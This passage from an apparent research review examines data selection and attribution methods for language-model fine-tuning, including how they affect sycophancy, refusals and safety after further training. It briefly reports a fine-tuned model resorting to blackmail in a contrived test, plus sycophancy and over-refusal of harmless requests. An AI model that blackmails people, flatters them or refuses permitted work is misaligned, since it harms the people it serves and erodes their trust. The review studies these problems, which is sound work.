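Neither explanation fully accounts for the bold formatting result. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks that mark bold text from the training documents, but the model used bold in as many of its answers as before. Yet training on coding data alone had produced less bold text, which suggests that the choice of data matters. The bold formatting result is the most surprising in the study and the one that most needs replication.

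Sycophancy in OLMo 3 is a better example of a diffuse behaviour. Blank and colleagues used a probe to rank the model's preference pairs and removed the top 60,000, but this did not reduce sycophancy. Removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had earlier cut a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Training on the 25,000 pairs that another method rated most sycophantic produced less than three points more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs. Matching the full effect took at least 75,000 pairs, drawn at random from the half of the data in which one large model's answers are preferred to a small model's.

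But elicitation alone can't explain the sycophancy, because it depended on which model's answers were labelled as preferred. The model gave up correct answers 35% of the time with the original labels in that half of the data and 0.6% of the time with the labels swapped, which is well below the rate before preference training.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes a similar contrast between changing data and removing it. The team fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of OLMo's prompts, with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it sometimes used blackmail in a contrived test. Training on OLMo's original answers to the same prompts did not produce these behaviours, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were largely responsible.

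The team then looked at the 734 prompts where either answer mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for these and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion about dates. Dropping the 734 prompts instead had almost no effect. The same happened for blackmail with 540 prompts involving role play. The rest of the data seems to be enough to produce the behaviour when the most relevant examples are missing, whereas different answers to those prompts train the model to do something else.

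### What a per-example score could find

A toy calculation shows why elicited behaviour defeats a filter. Suppose any example helps to bring out the assistant character, and the strength of a behaviour after $n$ examples is

$$B(n) = 1 - e^{-n/1000}.$$

With 25,000 examples, the behaviour is almost at full strength. Removing any quarter of them lowers it by less than one part in 100 million, and a developer would have to remove 97% of the data to halve it. At the start of training, one example adds about 0.001 to the behaviour's strength, so a one-step score would correctly rate every example as contributing. But leaving that same example out changes the strength at the end of the run by only about $10^{-14}$.

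A longer horizon would therefore make each score more accurate without making the filter more useful. The scores would correctly show that no single example matters, but they could not identify a small group to remove, because no small group is responsible for the behaviour. Even if some examples contributed more than others and the scores ranked them perfectly, removing the top quarter would still change almost nothing.

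Suppose instead that the behaviour is diffuse and the examples' contributions add up. Removing a random quarter of the data then lowers the behaviour by 25%. If the contributions are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20% of their mean, removing the quarter that a perfect score ranks highest lowers it by 31%. The difference would be hard to detect with a test of 100 questions. A longer horizon could help if the one-step score misjudged which contributions last, but it could gain at most those six points.

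Of the four causes of a wrong ranking, scoring examples in isolation therefore comes closest to explaining the failures. The same problem occurs with duplicate examples, but here it extends across the whole dataset. According to Google DeepMind, data attribution suits behaviours that depend on a few particular examples, not those that any large enough subset would cause.

The wrong target probably contributes too. The tests for OLMo's behaviours partly measure whether the model acts as an assistant, which is why the failed probe run looked like a success. EK-FAC's estimates are probably poor, given its result in the control, but that can't easily explain why the judge and the probe also failed. None of these experiments varied the horizon, so they provide no direct evidence of short-horizon bias.

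Some behaviours may look diffuse only because whole examples are scored. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) studied models that pick up another model's favourite animal by training on number sequences the other model wrote. When the animal was a dog and the model was Qwen2.5-3B, training on the 10% of tokens with the highest EK-FAC scores had the same effect as training on all of them. With whole sequences, it took about 30% of the data to match the full effect. On OLMo 3 7B, whole-sequence scores were close to useless for two of the three animals.

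The quality of the estimate mattered here, since EK-FAC consistently did better at the token level than cosine similarity between gradients, which is closer to an ordinary one-step score. But its success varied between animals and models, and Weckbecker and colleagues could not identify why. Token scores may also help less with broader behaviours. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) added traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence to a model's training and then tried to suppress them. For broad, diffuse traits, filtering tokens was less reliable than other interventions, such as steering the model's activations during training.

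### Rewriting influential examples

A developer can also use a score to decide which examples to change. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this on abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. It ranked 64,000 examples from Tulu 3 with EK-FAC and selected the 1,600 (2.5%) predicted to strengthen abstention most and the 1,600 predicted to weaken it most. It then retrained the model after deleting the selected examples, doubling their weight, or replacing their responses.

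Deleting or upweighting examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the size of the weight did not help. Replacing the responses with short statements saying that the model could not answer worked much better. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Predicted to strengthen, rewritten | Predicted to weaken, rewritten |
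|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

The models also abstained on more questions they should have answered. For OLMo 2 7B, the share of abstentions that were correct fell from 77% to between 68% and 71%.

These results do not show that the selected examples caused the original behaviour. Deleting 1,600 examples leaves 62,400 others, which may have much the same effect. Rewriting them adds 1,600 new demonstrations of abstention, and the score only determines which prompts they are paired with. Rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking, so even the sign of the score mattered less than one might expect. Many examples at both ends involved unanswerable questions, so the score seems to have been more reliable for locating examples where abstention was relevant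 than for predicting the effect of each original response.

The type of score did matter. On OLMo 2 1B, influence functions worked best for choosing which examples to rewrite. Most of the alternatives, including the plain one-step inner product and its cosine version, performed much closer to random choice.

The horizon may matter here as well. Rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen abstention often had a large effect early in training that later faded. Rewriting those predicted to weaken it could take longer to have an effect, but that effect kept growing and was the larger of the two by the end in three of the four models. A developer who compared the two choices early in training could therefore have picked the worse one. The comparison is between sets of 1,600 rewritten examples, not single examples, but the ranking did change during an ordinary fine-tuning run.

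The researchers tested safety refusals only on OLMo 2 7B. Rewriting the examples predicted to strengthen refusal raised the model's score on one set of harmful requests from 0.79 to 0.88, while rewriting random examples gave 0.80. Deleting examples gave 0.76 to 0.78, regardless of which ones. Replacing responses with statements of willingness to comply lowered the score to 0.33, but doing this to random examples lowered it almost as much, to 0.35.

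As refusals grew stronger, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.25 on XSTest, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers reasonably attribute this drop to over-refusal, but the score fell to the same 0.25 when they rewrote those examples to encourage compliance, so over-refusal is probably not the only thing that lowers it.

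## What selecting for the current task does to safety and to later fine-tuning

In the last two sections, researchers aimed their scores at a behaviour they wanted to change. More often, a developer selects data to improve a task such as mathematics, and the target set contains nothing about refusals or honesty. The score can then work as intended without controlling how the selected data affects the model's safety. A second difficulty is that models often go through further fine-tuning for another purpose after safety training.

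### Equal gains on the task, different behaviour

Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, derive the problem in a few lines. Let $\bar g_S$ be the average gradient of a selected set $S$. One step on it changes the target loss by about $-\eta\, g_V \cdot \bar g_S$. Now let $b$ be a measure of some behaviour, such as how readily the model refuses harmful requests, and let $g_b$ be its gradient. The same step changes $b$ by about $-\eta\, g_b \cdot \bar g_S$. After one step on $S$ or on a rival set $R$, the behaviour therefore differs by

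$$b(\theta_S) - b(\theta_R) \approx -\eta\, g_b \cdot (\bar g_S - \bar g_R).$$

Selecting examples by a task score controls only the inner product of their average gradient with the target gradient $g_V$. Suppose $g_V = (1, 0)$ and the refusal measure depends only on the second parameter, with gradient $(0, 1)$. Two sets of examples with average gradients $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$ have the same score. But after one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the first set lowers the refusal measure by 0.05 and the second raises it by 0.05. If the task loss does not depend on the second parameter, scoring over a longer horizon would not distinguish the two sets either.

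The derivation shows only that behaviour can drift. To measure the drift, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on a tenth of a pool of about 300,000 examples, changing only the selection rule. One rule selected the examples with the highest current loss, another those with the best external quality ratings, and a third a set spread across topics. The table gives averages over three runs, in percent except for length. Sycophancy is the rate at which the model goes along with false premises or leading opinions.

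| Selection rule | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Answer length (tokens) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| High loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |
| High quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |
| High quality, balanced | 71.4 | 81.9 | 10.5 | 190 | 25.2 |

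When examples were selected by loss rather than by quality, task scores differed by less than a point, but refusal rates on harmful requests differed by eight points. Training on high-loss data had the worse effect on safety, since the model refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the drift to the kinds of answers each selection rule over-represents. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the quality selection as in the pool, and the resulting model wrote the longest answers. Examples that agree with the user's premise were most over-represented in the high-loss selection, which produced the most sycophantic model. The explanation doesn't work for refusals. They were 1.25 times as common in the high-loss selection as in the pool, yet that model refused harmful requests less often.

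It is also unclear how much of the drift is noise, because Zeng and colleagues give the spread between runs only for the task score. They divide the change in each measure by that measure's standard deviation across runs with random selection, then combine the results into a single number for each rule. By that definition, the high-loss rule's total of 0.42 would mean that no measure moved by even half a standard deviation. Either they scaled the number differently or the changes are smaller than the noise.

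The last row of the table shows the results of their remedy, Alignment-Aware Selection. It labels each example for attributes such as length, refusal and agreement with the user, and penalises selections whose average attributes differ from the pool's. This kept nearly all of the task gain and brought the other measures close to their levels under random selection. The method protects only labelled attributes, and it would not help if training on the whole pool weakened the model's refusals.

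None of the rules used gradients, so the experiment does not show how much drift a one-step score would cause. The derivation applies to any selection rule, but the size of the effect depends on the data.

### When other training follows safety training

If a model will be fine-tuned again, a safety example's value depends partly on how well its effect survives that training. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect can capture this in principle, because one can trace the example's effect through the next stage's training steps, but whoever chooses the safety data seldom knows what that stage will contain.

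*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how later fine-tuning on harmless data can damage safety in a way that a one-step score misses. Springer, Lee and colleagues assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions in parameter space and that the aligned model sits at the optimum along them. Moving a distance $d$ in such a direction increases the safety loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda d^2$, where $\lambda$ is the curvature. The gradient of the safety loss is zero at the optimum, so scoring examples by the inner product of their gradients with it would make every example look harmless.

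They also assume that the new task's gradients start out almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions. As training moves the parameters, the curvature of the new task's loss turns those gradients, and the model accelerates towards the directions it had been avoiding. With a constant acceleration $\gamma$, it covers a distance of $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$ in time $t$, which costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4 .$$

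Springer and colleagues prove a lower bound on the damage during the early part of fine-tuning, and this bound grows 16-fold when the length of training doubles.

This would be purely short-horizon bias, because the target is right and the one-step estimate is exact. Real models probably don't fully meet the assumptions. SafeTulu's one-step filter compared training examples with unsafe answers, whose gradients do not vanish, and it did find data worth removing.

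### What makes refusals last

Many safety datasets answer every harmful request with much the same sentence. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, suspected that the wording of refusals matters, and compared these fixed refusals with tailored responses that explain why the particular request is harmful. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 9,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 safety examples of one kind or the other, then on 10,000 more ordinary examples. The table shows the share of harmful responses to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, before and after the second stage.

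| Model | Fixed refusals, before | Fixed refusals, after | Tailored, before | Tailored, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Tailored responses left every model safer at the end. Qwen and Mistral ended safer because they started safer, not because they lost less safety. Qwen lost more safety with tailored responses (its rate rose by 30 points) than with fixed ones (26 points). Only Llama clearly lost less with tailored responses. It also lost less in a second test, which trained it further on school mathematics. Its refusal rate fell from 67.7% to 34.2% with tailored responses, and from 60.6% to 16.2% with fixed ones.

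A comparison by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to isolating durability. For preference training, they sampled 50 responses to each prompt from the model itself and used different rules to choose the preferred response from the safe candidates. Some rules used perplexity under the model, which is low when the model assigns high probability to the response's tokens.

| Rule for choosing the safe response | Harmful responses after safety training | After further fine-tuning |
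|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |
| Lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |

The rule that looked worst right after safety training was best after further fine-tuning. The differences right after safety training are about as large as chance would produce with 520 requests, but the seven-point gap between the two perplexity rules after further fine-tuning is harder to attribute to chance. A developer who judged the rules right after safety training would have had no reason to choose the most durable one.

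A one-step score could also overrate fixed refusals. On four harmful prompts, the output-layer gradient of fixed refusals was eight times as long as that of tailored responses (58.6 against 7.3). An unrelated fixed sentence gave 54.4, so the length mostly reflects how unexpected the response is. The plain inner product, unlike cosine similarity, depends on gradient length, so it would favour fixed refusals unless their gradients point in a much worse direction. The gradients of fixed refusals and tailored responses were also nearly perpendicular, so a target set made of one kind of response may be a poor guide to the value of the other.

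Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued earlier that refusals are fragile because safety training is shallow, mainly changing the first few tokens of a response. They proposed training models to recover after an unsafe beginning. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this with fixed refusals. Straight after safety training, two of the three models were much less safe than with ordinary fixed refusals, and all three ended within about two points of where that method had left them. Those two models therefore declined less because they started out less safe.

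Jiaming Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models resist alignment and tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour because pretraining involves so much more data. According to the summary of their evidence in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), models trained on more aligned data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster when later data pushed the other way. *LoX* (2025) seems to contradict this, since Llama 2 7B kept more of its safety through later mathematics training if its safety training had used more data. The results may be compatible, because Ji and colleagues used later data that opposed the alignment, and mathematics data does not.

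Safety training can also last well. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models on preference pairs for safety and then on pairs for helpfulness. The tasks required the model to use simulated tools, and safety mostly meant taking care, for example by asking for a missing dosage instead of guessing it. If $s_S$ is the safety score after safety training alone, $s_H$ after helpfulness training alone, and $s_{SH}$ after both in that order, then

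$$\text{persistence} = \frac{s_{SH} - s_H}{s_S - s_H}.$$

On average, 84% of the safety gain persisted after helpfulness training, but only 4 to 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted when the order was reversed. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been weak, in which case most of the safety gain would have persisted even if the safety training wasn't durable. The large difference between the two orders fits that explanation. The study covers one benchmark and one training method, and uses LoRA adapters throughout.

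Some of the lost safety may be easy to restore. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts the mechanism that triggers refusals, which would explain why safety is fragile but recoverable. *DataRx* (2026) reports that mixing a few safety examples into the later data can offset much of the damage. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many makes the model start to refuse harmless requests. Adding these examples is up to whoever does the later fine-tuning, so durability matters most when that is someone other than the original developer, as with models whose weights anyone can download.

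None of these studies measured how long the effect of a single safety example lasts, and no published study seems to have done so. They compared kinds of response, amounts of data or, in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), whole datasets that resemble the later task to different degrees. The perplexity rule scores individual responses, but Zhang and colleagues tested it only on complete training sets. Perplexity is also a rough guide to lost safety, with a correlation of 0.49 to 0.67 within each of their three settings and only 0.28 when they pooled the results.

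### The myopia gap

Yang and colleagues, who ran the drift experiments, also studied fine-tuning in stages. They reuse the argument about equal gains, replacing $g_b$ with the gradient of the next stage's loss. Two selected sets can improve the current task equally, yet one can leave the model better prepared than the other to learn the next task.

They rank $K$ selection rules by performance on the current stage, and again by a long-run measure that combines final performance, speed of learning the next stage, forgetting, and robustness to unfamiliar data. The myopia gap is

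$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{K-1} \times \text{average of } \lvert \text{rank now} - \text{rank in the long run} \rvert .$$

It is zero if the two rankings agree. The main training sequence runs from general instructions through mathematics, code and reasoning to safety, with a quarter of the data selected at each stage. Selecting examples by gradient gave the highest score on the current stage, 62.4 against 58.2 for random selection. But the model then learned the next stage more slowly (0.52 against 0.61 on a measure of early progress) and forgot more of the earlier stages (9.4 points against 4.8). The contrast was greatest when the next stage had little in common with the current one, such as when safety followed mathematics.

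These figures are best treated as an illustration. The paper describes an 8-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, but it also refers to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics" and to what "the intended implementation" does, so it is unclear how far the experiments were full training runs. The reported gaps are also puzzling. Gradient selection goes from first of seven rules to last on the published averages, which would be a gap of 1 under the definition, but the paper lists 0.47. The paper's gradient rule also ranks examples mainly by gradient length, so it is not the one-step score used in LESS or TracIn.

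Their remedy, Long-Horizon Aware Selection, adds three terms to an immediate score $u(z)$:

$$s(z) = u(z) + \lambda\, c(z) + \mu\, p(z) - \rho\, a(z).$$

Here $c$ rewards examples unlike those already selected, $p$ rewards agreement with a small set of examples that represents future tasks, and $a$ penalises repeated choices from the same skill or gradient direction. The weights $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\rho$ set how much each term counts. The term $p$ is effectively another immediate score with a broader target set, and a developer could include safety examples in that set.

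In the reported results, this scored one point below gradient selection (61.4) on the current stage but did best on next-stage learning (0.67) and forgetting (3.9). Selecting for diversity alone came fairly close on those two measures, at 0.63 and 4.3, but scored only 59.5 on the current stage.

### Leaving out examples with large gradients

Bach and colleagues protect a model's existing safety using only information from the current training step. For each batch, their selector drops examples with unusually high or low loss, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradient lengths are closest to the remaining examples' median. It needs no safety data or target set.

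Three aligned models were fine-tuned on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension, in that order. The table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench in percent, averaged over the four stages.

| Model | No selection | Random fifth | Medium gradients | Smallest gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.7 | 31.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2 | 31.9 | 18.3 | 13.3 |
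| Qwen3 4B | 16.6 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

On Qwen3 4B, the rate stayed between 2.7% and 6.0% when the selector kept 10% to 40% of each batch. Part of the benefit comes from training on less data, since random selection also helped. Keeping the examples with the smallest gradients was even safer, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. On the new tasks, the medium-gradient rule scored about as well as ordinary fine-tuning with Llama and better with the two Qwen models, but training took 1.5 times as long.

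A simpler experiment supports the same conclusion. Bach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 3,000 general instructions chosen in different ways. The attack success rate afterwards was 18.4% when the examples had the largest gradients, 12.7% when they were random and 5.8% when they had medium gradients. The large-gradient model's outputs were also closest to those of the original pretrained model, as expected if models spring back towards their pretrained state. The evidence that those gradients point back towards the pretrained parameters is weaker, because it appeared only in parts of the final layer, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.41.

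Limiting the length of the gradients while keeping all the examples helped much less, lowering the rate on Qwen2.5 7B only from 36.7% to 31.2%. Bach and colleagues conclude that the problem is the examples rather than the size of the steps. But this is a weak test of step size, because they trained with AdamW, which already adjusts its steps for gradient size.

The large-gradient examples were mostly ordinary tasks with very short answers, such as classification. They averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 55 for medium gradients and 202 for the smallest. LESS corrects for this same link between length and gradient size. The rule may therefore work largely by removing terse answers that clash with the aligned model's usual style. Bach and colleagues did not compare it with a filter on answer length, which would take almost no computation.

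Bach and colleagues' results show that a rule based only on the next step can still protect something that matters many steps later. They also give reason to be cautious about the plain inner product, which tends to select the examples that this rule excludes. A developer could rank examples by cosine similarity to the task and choose only from those with moderate gradients, but Bach and colleagues did not test that combination.

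## How selection methods compare with random choice

A selector is only worth using if it beats drawing the same number of examples at random, which takes almost no computation. In instruction tuning, which trains a model on varied requests with good responses, random choice has been surprisingly hard to beat. But a tie with random choice can have any of the four causes, and few experiments show which one is responsible.

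### Two large comparisons from 2024

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, tested six selectors on two large pools. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5, which has over a million examples, and about 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. Each selector chose 10,000 examples for fine-tuning Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and the researchers also drew five random sets of 10,000. The table gives average benchmark scores.

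| Pool and model | Five random draws | LESS | Best of the six selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 | 57.0 to 59.3 | 55.5 | 59.6 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 | 51.6 to 54.0 | 50.8 | 53.5 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 | 58.5 to 59.6 | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 | 52.8 to 54.4 | 53.5 | 54.6 |

LESS did worse than every random draw in three of the four settings. No selector beat the best random draw by more than a point. None was significantly better than random, but the significance test was weak. It seems to have pooled results from different benchmarks, whose scores ranged from about 35 to over 80, and that spread would make a difference of one or two points hard to detect.

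The test also put LESS at a disadvantage. LESS needs a target set, and Xia, Yu and colleagues used 1,000 random examples from each pool as that set. A selector that aims at the average of a pool can gain little over a random sample of it. Scoring each example in isolation also caused some of the poor results. When the researchers grouped OpenHermes into clusters and took high scorers from each, LESS improved by 0.9 points on Qwen2 and 0.5 on Llama 3, and a selector based on cross-entropy improved by 3.2 and 4.9.

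In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) tested four selectors that don't use gradients. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples chosen from four pools of 15,000 to 196,000. Only DEITA, which combines a quality score with a check for similarity to examples already chosen, consistently beat random choice in head-to-head comparisons of the models' answers. On one pool, another selector looked best when it chose 5,000 examples and worst when it chose 10,000.

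Selection often took more computation than it saved. On a pool of 52,000 examples, running DEITA cost about $34, while training on the whole pool cost about $16. Still, selection had some value. When Diddee and Ippolito trained models on random samples of the examples that no selector had chosen, those models were usually worse than all the others.

### Why random choice does well

A random sample contains roughly the same mixture of subjects as the pool it is drawn from. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) argue that this coverage is why random selection works well. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on 1% to 75% of three question-answering datasets, and choosing examples at random often worked as well as or better than choosing them by five measures of difficulty. They then clustered each dataset and measured how far each selection's mixture of clusters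 differed from the full dataset's. Accuracy fell as this difference grew, with rank correlations of −0.71 to −0.90. Selection size may explain part of this correlation, since larger selections both cover more of the dataset and train better models.

A selector that took one example from each of many clusters did about as well as random choice on these datasets. On the much more varied Tulu 3, it beat every other method for small selections. *H-MSAE* (2026), which combines coverage with quality, also beat random choice when selecting 50,000 of Tulu 3's 939,000 examples, at three model sizes.

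Coverage matters for safety because random choice also roughly preserves the proportion of safety examples. If 10% of a pool consists of refusals, about 10% of a large random sample will too. A selector that ranks examples by their value for mathematics may not preserve that proportion.

### Counting the computation

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared selection methods on a pool of 5.8 million examples. The best method, RDS+, uses no gradients. It represents each example by a weighted average of the model's internal activations and picks the most similar candidate for each target example in turn. Llama 2 7B scored an average of 50.9 after training on 326,000 examples that RDS+ selected for seven tasks at once. With random selection, it scored 47.5 when the examples were drawn equally from each source and 44.5 when they were drawn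 without that balancing.

Scoring the pool takes computation that a developer could use for training. For a model with $N$ parameters, processing a token takes about $2N$ operations, and training on it takes about $6N$. Ivison and colleagues trained for two epochs, which takes about $12N$ per token. If examples are equally long, scoring 5.8 million of them takes about as much computation as training on 970,000. That is almost 100 times the computation needed to train on a selection of 10,000, but only about three times the computation needed for 326,000. RDS+ began to make up for its scoring computation at around 326,000 examples. Beyond that, it beat random choice by about two points on average while using less total computation.

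LESS needed three rounds of gradients, or about $18N$ per token. Scoring the entire pool would have taken 1.5 times as much computation as training on all of it for two epochs, so LESS was run only on a pool of 200,000. From that pool it selected 10,000 examples separately for each task and averaged 44.2, compared with 42.2 for balanced random choice and 46.4 for RDS+. A one-step score therefore beat random choice when its targets matched the tests, although each selector had only one run and random choice had three.

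The choice of target could matter more than the choice of selection method. Ivison and colleagues selected 939,000 examples from an unfiltered version of the Tulu 3 pool to train Llama 3.1 8B. The selection method RDS+ averaged 76.1 when its targets came from the evaluation tasks, compared with 74.7 for balanced random choice. When the target was hard chat requests, RDS+ raised the chat score but averaged only 67.3. They did not analyse safety, which an unsuitable target could similarly harm without lowering any task score.

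### Does a one-step ranking survive training?

Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues tested this more directly in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026). They sorted a pool of examples into ten bands by similarity to a target set, then trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. On all five tasks, training on closer bands gave a lower target loss when similarity was measured with LESS's gradients. Similarity based on activations or text embeddings predicted the loss poorly.

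They then selected 500 to 10,000 examples with three seeds. Selecting with LESS's gradients gave the lowest target loss on every task, but the best task score on only three of the five. Its advantage over random choice generally shrank as the selection grew. LESS also did better when it picked candidates for each target example in turn than when it followed its original rule and took the top-scoring candidates.

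A one-step ranking can predict the target loss at the end of a short run. The bigger problem in Nayak and colleagues' experiments was that a lower target loss often did not improve the task score. But they measured the loss on the same examples they had used for selection, and they did not test whether a longer horizon would lower it further.

### Uneven influence across tasks

When LESS selects examples for several tasks at once, tasks with high influence scores can dominate the selection. LESS ranks each example by the task it helps most, and Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* that influence scores run higher for some tasks than for others.

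They selected from UltraInteract, a pool of about 289,000 reasoning examples, to train Llama 3 8B for seven tasks. Among the 10% of examples that LESS chose, nearly a third had their highest influence on MMLU. Only 1% had it on IFEval, a test of instruction following. Their remedy, BIDS, puts the scores on a common scale. If $A_{ij}$ is the influence of training example $i$ on target example $j$, BIDS replaces it with

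$$\frac{A_{ij}-\mu_j}{\sigma_j},$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores for target $j$. It then repeatedly adds the example that most exceeds the current selection's average influence on any one target. The table gives average scores across the seven tasks.

| Share of the pool | Random | LESS | BIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43.4 | 43.9 | 44.6 |
| 10% | 44.9 | 44.4 | 46.0 |
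| 15% | 45.7 | 45.2 | 46.1 |

BIDS beat random choice by 1.2 points at the smallest size and 0.4 at the largest. LESS scored no better than random choice on MMLU at 10%, even though that task dominated its ranking. It beat random choice on IFEval by at least 1.5 points at every size, although IFEval was among the tasks with the fewest dedicated examples. Its clearest losses were on a reasoning test, where it scored two to three points lower than random choice.

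The same mismatch could leave safety examples out of a mixed selection. Suppose the scores for a mathematics target average 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, and those for a refusal target average 0.002 with a standard deviation of 0.001. A refusal three standard deviations above average scores 0.005, half as much as an average mathematics example. On the common scale it scores 3 and ranks near the top. If refusal scores were the larger ones instead, refusals could fill the selection and the model could refuse too much.

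No published study seems to have tested this for safety. None of Dai and colleagues' seven tasks measures safety. Reddy and colleagues came closest by scoring all of Tulu 3 against unsafe answers, but those scores did not have to compete with scores for other tasks. Adding random safety examples may not be a reliable alternative, because *DataRx* reports highly inconsistent results from doing so.

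### Scoring the next step throughout a run

Some recent methods compute new one-step scores during training. LOOM, a method by Chen and colleagues, does this with leave-one-out gradient matching. Earlier gradient-matching methods chose examples whose combined gradient resembled that of the whole batch. The batch's average gradient includes each candidate's own gradient, so part of a candidate's score comes from its similarity to itself. For a batch of $B$ examples, this adds $\lVert g_j\rVert^2/B$ to the score of candidate $j$.

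Suppose a batch has 128 examples. A noisy candidate has a squared gradient length of 100 and an average inner product of 0.5 with the other examples' gradients. A cleaner candidate has a squared length of 5 and an average inner product of 1. With self-credit, where a candidate's own gradient counts toward its target, the noisy candidate scores 1.28 and the cleaner one 1.03. LOOM leaves each candidate out of its own target, so the noisy candidate scores 0.5 and the cleaner one scores 1.

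Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models separately on each of four tasks, keeping 64 of 128 candidates at each step. The table shows scores averaged over four seeds.

| Model | Random half | Whole batch | GREATS | LOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 70.9 |

One-step scoring therefore still helped at the end of a full fine-tuning run. Reweighting all 128 candidates worked as well as keeping 64, so LOOM's advantage comes mainly from giving noisy examples less weight. This may also limit its short-horizon bias, since LOOM is designed to follow the step that ordinary training would take without the noise. But when Chen and colleagues pooled the four training sets, LOOM gave too little weight to the smallest source, which made up 5% of the data. Computing a separate target for each source fixed this. Safety examples could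 be underweighted in the same way if they are rare in the pool.

*OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) tested one-step scores over full pretraining runs of 4.2 billion tokens for a 124-million-parameter model and 14 billion for a 720-million-parameter one. At each step, the selector scored twice as many candidates as it needed, using gradients adjusted for the optimizer. With AdamW, selection lowered the loss on the target tasks by 0.119 for the smaller model and 0.104 for the larger, compared with ordinary training on the same number of tokens. Selection made almost no difference with Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each parameter's update.

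These gains depend on not counting the rejected candidates. When Fan and colleagues compared runs that had processed the same number of tokens, including those scored and then discarded, ordinary training did better with all five optimizers. With the Muon optimizer on the smaller model, an advantage from selection shrank during training and became a slight disadvantage by the end (a loss 0.015 higher). Short-horizon bias would produce this pattern, but each configuration was run with only one seed, so it could easily be noise.

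A selector has less information in reinforcement learning, because there is no gradient to compute until the model has generated answers. *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) has the model attempt each candidate problem 16 times and computes the update that the rewards would produce. It ranks problems by the cosine similarity between this update and the average update for a small target set. At the start of each round, it rescores 5,120 problems and keeps 1,280, which adds about 65% to the computation.

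They compared this with random choice in three settings:

- With random rewards for half of the problems, Qwen3 8B averaged 44.4 on competition mathematics after 100 steps, against 37.2 for random choice.
- When only 12% of the pool came from the target task, a number game, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 34.0 after 50 steps, against 10.4.
- On a large web collection with many problems of little use, the average over several tests was 47.1 after 100 steps, against 45.0.

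The first two pools had obvious defects that a selector could find. The last setting is closer to ordinary practice, and the advantage over random choice was only about two points. The published tables don't report how much results varied between training runs. In the first setting, the share of selected problems with random rewards rose from 18% to 30% over 100 steps, so GradAlign's scores became less discriminating even though it kept recomputing them.

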